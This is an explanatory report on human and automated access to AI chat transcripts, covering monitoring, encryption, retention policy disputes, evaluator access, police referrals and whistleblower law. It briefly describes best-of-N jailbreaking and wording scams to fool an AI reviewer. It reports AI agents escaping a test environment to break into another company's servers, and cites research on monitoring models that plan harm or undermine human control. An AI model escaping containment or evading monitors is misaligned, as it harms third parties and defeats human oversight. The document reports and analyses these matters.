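Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate privacy test, a model rated how identifying the text was at each stage of Clio's process, and private details were rarer in the later stages. That result is encouraging, but the rating model could miss the same private details as the models it was checking.

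The thresholds also work only if the accounts belong to different people. Someone who opened 49 accounts and filled them with imitations of the tenant's chat could bring her group up to a minimum of 50. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one conversation barely changes the results, though the results lose some detail.

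Researchers have since used similar methods on a large scale. Anthropic used Clio to study about four million conversations for its first Economic Index report, in February 2025. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers and their co-authors used software to classify messages so they didn't have to read the messages themselves.

Clio is also cheap, at about $50 per 100,000 conversations according to Anthropic's paper, so the example operation could summarise its million monthly transcripts for around $500. But the summaries wouldn't replace the 500 readers, because most readers have to decide what to do about a particular user. When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it found a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. A summary can point to such a network, but somebody still has to check which accounts belong to it before banning them.

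### AI models as first reviewers

In August 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 labelled content about as well as lightly trained human moderators, but worse than experienced ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that runs a check needing little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The filter blocked 0.05% of real traffic, half the false-flag rate in the example operation. But this figure counts every blocked request, and doesn't show how many were harmless.

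Suppose the example operation puts an AI reviewer between the classifier and the readers, and the reviewer dismisses 90% of the harmless flags and 5% of the real threats. Both rates are invented.

| | Before AI review | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats a day | 450 | about 428 |
| Harmless flags a day | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Readers needed | about 505 | about 55 |

If one reader in 100 is still dishonest, improper openings fall from 200 a month to about 22. But the remaining readers see a much more sensitive selection of chats, since about one in 13 contains a real threat, up from one in 112.

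The company also misses about 22 more threats a day. People could look for them by reading some of the conversations the model dismissed, but only about one in 2,000 of these would contain a threat. Ten readers checking 1,000 a day between them would find one every two days on average. Without these checks, the company wouldn't know how many threats its model was missing. The 5% error rate may be optimistic too, because the model that sorted security alarms in Canale's simulations wrongly dismissed far more.

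People can trick an AI reviewer even though they can't bribe it. A fraud gang that bribes one of 500 human readers can influence the review of only a small share of conversations. If the gang finds a way to word its scam that the model classifies as fiction, the same wording may work in every conversation until the company notices. A company can make this harder by using two different models and sending the conversations they disagree on to human readers.

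Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that human reviewers help to tell real misuse from false alarms. Microsoft has people review the flagged prompts that its models can't judge confidently. At OpenAI, people still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to refer a user to the police.

### Customer-held keys and confidential computing

An AI reviewer doesn't stop an engineer from opening the database where the company keeps the conversations, but encryption can if the engineer has no access to the key.

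Suppose a bank stores its employees' conversations with an AI model in its own cloud account and encrypts them with a key it controls. An employee of the AI company who copied the files would get only scrambled text. To scan a conversation, monitoring software sends a request to the bank's key service to unlock it. The bank can record each request and withdraw the software's permission at any time.

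Once the software unlocks the conversation, though, the plain text is in the computer's memory. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "Our employees can’t see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can’t see it", because the AI company's software still has to read the text. An engineer who controls that software, or the computer it runs on, might be able to read the text too.

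Confidential computing protects text while a computer is working on it. The processor reserves part of its memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip, so the computer's administrator can't read that part. The customer can then check what is running there through a process called remote attestation:

1. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software in the protected area.
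2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version of the software.
4. If they match, the customer's computer sends its data, or the key to it, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

If an engineer adds a line that copies every prompt to his own server, the hash changes and the customer's computer refuses to connect.

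The hardware can fail, however. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secrets from protected areas, including the keys used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a contractor reviewing chats remotely could not use it, but a dishonest data-centre technician might.

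OpenAI began testing confidential computing with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the system keeps prompts and responses encrypted while it processes them in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system was at the alpha stage and had no published price.

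### The dispute over 30-day retention

Much of this work began because business customers objected to AI companies keeping their data. The dispute started with the 30-day retention rule of 9 June 2026, which Anthropic justified by pointing to attacks spread across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A reviewer can recognize the attack by looking at the requests together, even though each one looks like a single failed attempt.

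Some customers refused to accept the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the questions. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models. Many regulated firms would also have had to change their contracts and tell their own customers that another company was storing their data.

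In August Anthropic was still defending its data retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

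OpenAI chose not to follow Anthropic. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, citing Bloomberg, names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule.

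Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends the customer alerts. Competition with OpenAI may have affected the timing, but Anthropic probably didn't design the system in those 13 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group of large financial institutions had spent months working on it with Anthropic.

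| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, for data stored at OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses this option |
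| What the AI company's staff receive | The conversation, after a serious flag | The type and severity of the risk | No signal mentioned |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

OpenAI's staff learn that something looks wrong even if the customer wants to hide it, which matters if the customer is a fraudulent business. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen if such a customer ignored the alerts.

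Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The system worked through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). For some Amazon and Google services, the cloud provider runs the checks instead of Anthropic.

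It is less clear whether OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, has moved beyond early testing. OpenAI said it would begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is uncertain whether the paper was published. In late November 凤凰网 listed the system as part of OpenAI's business privacy package, but didn't mention a white paper or how many customers were using the system.

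### What happens to the insider risk?

If these systems work as described, the AI company's reviewers can no longer browse a covered customer's conversations, sell them or look up someone they know. Other people with access can still misuse it.

Most obviously, the systems don't cover consumers. Axios reports that OpenAI's system is for eligible business and API customers, and that the settings for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans stay the same. OpenAI's staff or contractors could still read the chats of the user who asked where his former partner parks his car and the user who asked about lithium.

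People also still review images of suspected child sexual abuse, even for customers with zero data retention. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review. Mistakes here can be especially intrusive. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Human review may expose such a picture to a stranger, but without it a software error could lead to a police investigation of the father.

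Appeals create another need for readers. Suppose a bank's engineer asks an AI model to test the bank's own defences, and OpenAI receives an alert for a severe cyber risk. A label can't show whether the engineer had permission. To keep its access, the bank may have to send OpenAI the conversation, including details of the bank's security flaws. The bank can choose what to send, which is an improvement, but someone at OpenAI still has to read and judge it. In the abstract of a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

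The few engineers who can update the monitoring software have a great deal of power. Attestation can prove that a server is running version 8 of the software, but not that version 8 is free of code that leaks data. A dishonest engineer might hide stolen text in the alerts. If OpenAI's alerts had a hypothetical 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible alerts, so each could carry two digits and eight could carry a 16-digit card number. A 90-page medical file would take about 180,000 alerts at one character each, which somebody should notice. Limiting alerts to fixed categories and severity levels is therefore a useful protection, and adding a free-text explanation would weaken it badly.

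An engineer could also write a rule that raises an alert whenever a conversation mentions a certain dissident. The company can reduce both risks by having a second engineer approve each update and letting outsiders inspect the software. Requiring approval makes much more sense for updates than for 50,000 openings a day, because there are far fewer updates. But as of late August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

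Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems leave the customer's own staff to read conversations. Pogorelec says an alert from Anthropic's system, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses, but the customer holds the full text and will often need to open it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says of OpenAI's system that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation but does not remove it.

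Suppose a firm has 2,000 employees who each start ten AI conversations a day. If the monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand, the firm gets 20 false alerts a day. If two people investigate these alerts, each has a one-in-two chance of receiving any given case, compared with one in 500 in the example operation. The investigators also know their colleagues, and one might learn that the woman at the next desk has asked about fertility treatment, or that someone is preparing to report the firm to a regulator.

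This may still be a good trade-off for a large bank, because its investigators are already cleared to read confidential material and must follow the bank's rules. A small firm may have no access logs or second approver, and the employee whose account raised the alert may also run security. The bank's employees have no say in the choice, even though a colleague may now read their conversations.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies in its announcement where raw reasoning traces go. If a company kept the traces after handing over the prompts and answers, its staff might still find the private details in them. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals, and reasoning traces belong on that list.

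### A Sealed Mode for consumers

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, proposes bringing similar protection to consumers in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). He compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users about it in the interface.

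Christakis's proposed "Sealed Mode" would be a clearly labelled option for sensitive topics such as health. The company would not use these chats to train models or influence advertisements, and it would keep any personalisation separate from the user's other chats. It would also delete the chats on a strict schedule, minimise human review and use cryptography to limit staff access. Christakis leaves the technical design open.

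The case for Sealed Mode is that relying on warnings demands too much of users. When a chatbot responds kindly to someone's fears about a lump in her breast, it encourages her to go on, even if a notice at the bottom of the screen warns against sharing confidential information. Existing privacy features may also mislead people. ChatGPT has let users lock chats behind a PIN since October 2026, but Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that this doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or uses them for training. A PIN may stop a husband from opening her chats on her phone, but it wouldn't stop him from seeing them if he worked as a reader at OpenAI.

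One objection is that dangerous users would choose the sealed option too. A man who wants to poison his wife could ask about drug doses under the "health" label, and the company couldn't be sure of his purpose without examining what he wrote. Automated checks could still refuse the request, but they would be less reliable if he spread his questions over several weeks, unless the system kept some record of the earlier ones.

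It is also unclear who would investigate an alert about a consumer, who has no security team as a bank does. If the system sent the alert about the poisoner to the account holder, it would warn the poisoner. If it sent the conversation to the company's staff, the mode would no longer be fully sealed. Christakis asks for minimal human review rather than none, so a small team could open the most serious cases, but the design would have to prevent that team from opening the others.

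Privacy can harm users who are in danger. Someone who writes that he has taken an overdose may need a person to call an ambulance. The chatbot can urge him to call one himself, or offer to share the conversation with a crisis service, but he may refuse. But some people would never mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot if they believed staff might read the conversation and send the police. Sealed Mode might persuade them to ask for help, though nobody has tested this.

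Companies may also object to the expense, since they would need special hardware and would give up training data and advertising income. The technology seems less of an obstacle. Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, already uses confidential computing for consumers' chats. A larger company could start with health conversations and let automated systems suspend the sealed option after repeated serious alerts. A user who thought the suspension was a mistake could decide which messages to show a human reviewer.

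## When may a reader pass on what they have read?

Even if software takes over most of the reading, a few people will still read the most serious conversations, and sometimes they will have a good reason to show one to someone outside the company.

Suppose reader 212 opens transcript B, in which a model gave a user working instructions for a nerve agent. She exports a copy and sends it to an outsider. If a rival company paid her for it, she has stolen it. If the outsider is an evaluator whom her employer asked to study such failures, she has done her job. If she sends it to California's attorney general after her managers assured the authorities that the model couldn't do this, the law may protect her from dismissal as a whistleblower. In all three cases, the audit trail contains the same entry, showing that reader 212 exported transcript B at 16:40.

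To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know who received the copy, who had agreed to the transfer and whether the copy contained more than the recipient needed. The company can settle all of this in advance for an evaluator. But a whistleblower can't ask the managers she is reporting for approval, and the company may treat her like the thief unless she has a separate reporting channel that those managers can't read or close.

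### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

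The dismissals came after OpenAI disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had also led a 2025 paper on whether people can catch a model planning something harmful by reading its raw reasoning trace.

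Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department never removed that access, although she asked it to when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. If her account is right, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege, because she still had access after the task ended. The IT request and the email log should show whether she is right, but OpenAI has not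 published either.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied being the source of a 1 September article in *The Information* about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and Korbak believed he was following policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. The three asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside ones.

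OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that it shared with reporters, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations.

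OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three fired safety researchers allegedly mishandled. A spokesperson called it "research information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC. Neither side has suggested that the information included users' transcripts or raw reasoning traces. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no outside review of either account.

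OpenAI hasn't published the details of the dismissals, so the remaining staff don't have a clear idea of what the three did wrong, and the safest response for anyone in Korbak's old job is to tell evaluators less. An employer may have good legal reasons for withholding such details. A written list of what staff may send to each evaluator would protect both OpenAI and its employees, because either could use it to show whether a disclosure was allowed.

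OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment.

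### What evaluators may read and publish

The letter of 8 October expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI hasn't ended its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

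Evaluators had been able to see raw reasoning traces before then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This control over disclosure meant the companies did not need to hide the traces from METR.

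Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It provides the devices and workspace, but Transluce takes no payment.

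Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

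METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They include samples of the model's attempts and OpenAI's records of suspected misbehaviour. This material should reveal much less about users than a queue of flagged chats, but it could still contain some of their text, since OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless people opt out.

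Bringing evaluators onto the premises also has a security advantage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research institute GovAI, argues that companies can give deeper access this way while keeping stronger security controls. An evaluator using an OpenAI laptop in an OpenAI office is easier to supervise than one who has downloaded the traces at home, though he could still memorise a training trick and mention it to a friend at another lab. OpenAI's published protocols include cooling-off periods, presumably to reduce that risk.

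The rules on talking to staff are harder to defend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

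Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. The confirmation rule fairly gives OpenAI a chance to correct her if she has misread a chart. But it also requires her to let her employer know that she is talking, and after the October dismissals she may decide to keep quiet. If she does speak and OpenAI refuses to confirm her account, Apollo can't protect her by disclosing the refusal, but it can avoid falsely reassuring readers of the report if it also explains how the refusal limits the findings.

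Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

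Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use the next day, but less sense for a finding that the company had misdescribed its own safeguards, because delaying that finding mostly benefits the company.

### Police referrals and Tumbler Ridge

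OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might also give a user's conversation to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had read some of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025. An automated system had flagged the account because the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police.

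OpenAI's leaders decided against alerting the police. The company banned the account but made no contact with them until after the shooting. It said it had considered a referral but had not found a credible or imminent plan, which its rules required before a referral. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name.

OpenAI then loosened its criteria. It told the Canadian government that a case could now qualify for referral even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, and that it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police. In April Altman apologised to the town. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later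 returned them. A warning might have prompted them to look again, or they might only have added it to their existing file.

None of the safeguards in the earlier sections would have changed the outcome, because the right people had opened the conversation for a legitimate reason and several of them had noticed the danger. The decision depended on the threshold for a referral and on who had the final say.

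A low threshold also harms people. Suppose the investigators in the example operation recognise all 450 real threats that reach them each day, but wrongly judge one in 100 of the 50,000 harmless flags to be dangerous. If they refer every case they think is dangerous, the police receive 950 a day, 500 of which concern harmless people. These will include novelists, and frightened teenagers who find armed officers at the door. The police might also stop reading the referrals carefully, as approvers stop reading requests. For borderline cases, it is better to let a reviewer who disagrees with a refusal send the case to a second decision-maker within hours, and to record both decisions with reasons.

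The law allowed OpenAI to choose whether to tell the authorities. In the United States, a communications provider may give the authorities the content of messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't have to. Courts haven't settled how far such rules cover chatbots. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies.

One of the dozen employees could have called the Canadian police without permission, but at serious personal risk. Whistleblower laws mainly protect staff who report wrongdoing by their employer, so they may not protect a reader who reports a dangerous user against orders.

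### Data-protection law and the EU's AI code

The Federal Trade Commission's orders bind only the companies they name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, including American AI companies, and several of its articles limit what readers may do:

- Article 25 requires a company to make sure that, by default, it processes only the personal data each purpose needs, including by limiting who can reach it.
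- Article 28 requires a contracting firm to act on the company's documented instructions, bind its readers to confidentiality and get written authorisation before it passes work to another firm.
- Articles 29 and 32 forbid anyone with access to use the data except on the company's instructions, unless the law requires it, and oblige the company to take security measures that fit the risk.

If the man in Recife who lent his account to his brother had been reading Portuguese users' chats, the firm in Manila would have needed written authorisation to bring in the gig platform, and the brother would have had no right to read them. The regulation does not limit how many people may read chats, require a second person's approval or specify what a log must contain. A regulator has to judge whether letting 500 people search the chats, for example, is appropriate, and often does so after something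 has gone wrong. Breaches of these articles can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Users can also find out when and why someone looked at their data, and sometimes who it was. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled on a complaint from a man who was an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank, Pankki S. He had learned that colleagues had opened his customer records, and he wanted to know who they were. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

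If a chatbot user suspects that his ex-wife has read his conversations, the date and stated purpose of the access may be enough to start an investigation. But he has to ask for them, and the company can't provide them if it never logged the access.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the makers of general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. For the most powerful models, the code's security section includes measures against insider threats, such as background checks on employees and contractors, and training in how to recognise and report an insider. However, the checks apply only to people who could obtain a model's unreleased weights, so they don't cover a contractor who reads a thousand users' medical questions but can't reach the weights. The GDPR protects the medical questions, but neither it nor the code specifically protects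 a raw reasoning trace from a test that involved no real person, even though a rival might pay well for it.

### Whistleblowers and confidentiality agreements

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Ordinary whistleblower laws offered limited help, because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

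California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills that gap. Developers of the most advanced models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

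The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people and more kinds of problems. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in many areas, including privacy, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The two laws also differ in who may receive the information.

| Recipient | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the company | Protected if they manage the employee or can investigate the issue | Protected through the company's reporting channel |
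| A public authority | Protected for the state attorney general and federal authorities | Protected for the authority responsible |
| An outside evaluator | Not on the list | Not normally protected |
| A journalist or the public | Not on the list | Protected only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or an authority's failure to act |

Suppose a reader discovers that her company lets hundreds of contractors search European users' chats by name, although it has told regulators that nobody can. If she works in Dublin, she can report this to Ireland's data-protection authority, whether the AI company or a subcontractor employs her, and her confidentiality agreement can't take that right away. If she works in San Francisco, SB 53 probably won't help her, because a privacy breach is not a catastrophic risk, a term the act reserves for harms such as the death or serious injury of more than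 50 people in a single incident. She might instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality to a government agency. If she works for a contracting firm in Nairobi, she may have seen none of these rules except her confidentiality agreement, and neither the Californian nor the EU law is likely to protect her.

SB 53 also leaves out many readers in California, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak's work on the Hugging Face investigation might well qualify, but a contractor who rates answers about recipes would not. The act doesn't list METR as a recipient either, so an employee who tells METR more than the company has approved can't rely on SB 53, even if METR is the organisation best able to understand the problem. The employee could take the same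 facts to the attorney general, but staff there may need months to learn enough about reinforcement learning to understand them. Adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients would be a modest change, provided they had to keep trade secrets and users' data confidential.

How much the reader takes also matters. The EU directive lifts liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It also doesn't excuse her if she committed a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. A screenshot of the search box and the internal rules for using it would probably be enough to prove her point about the contractors. If she also sent the regulator 5,000 users' conversations, she would expose the people she was trying to protect, and the company would have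 a much stronger case against her. American federal law similarly protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who post them online.

Companies could make careful reporting easier with an internal channel that lets a reader cite a transcript by its case number. An investigator outside her management line could then open the transcript without her having to copy anything, so the security team would have no export to mistake for theft. The channel would need its own access log that her managers can't read, because an entry showing that someone had opened a report about them would alert them to the complaint.
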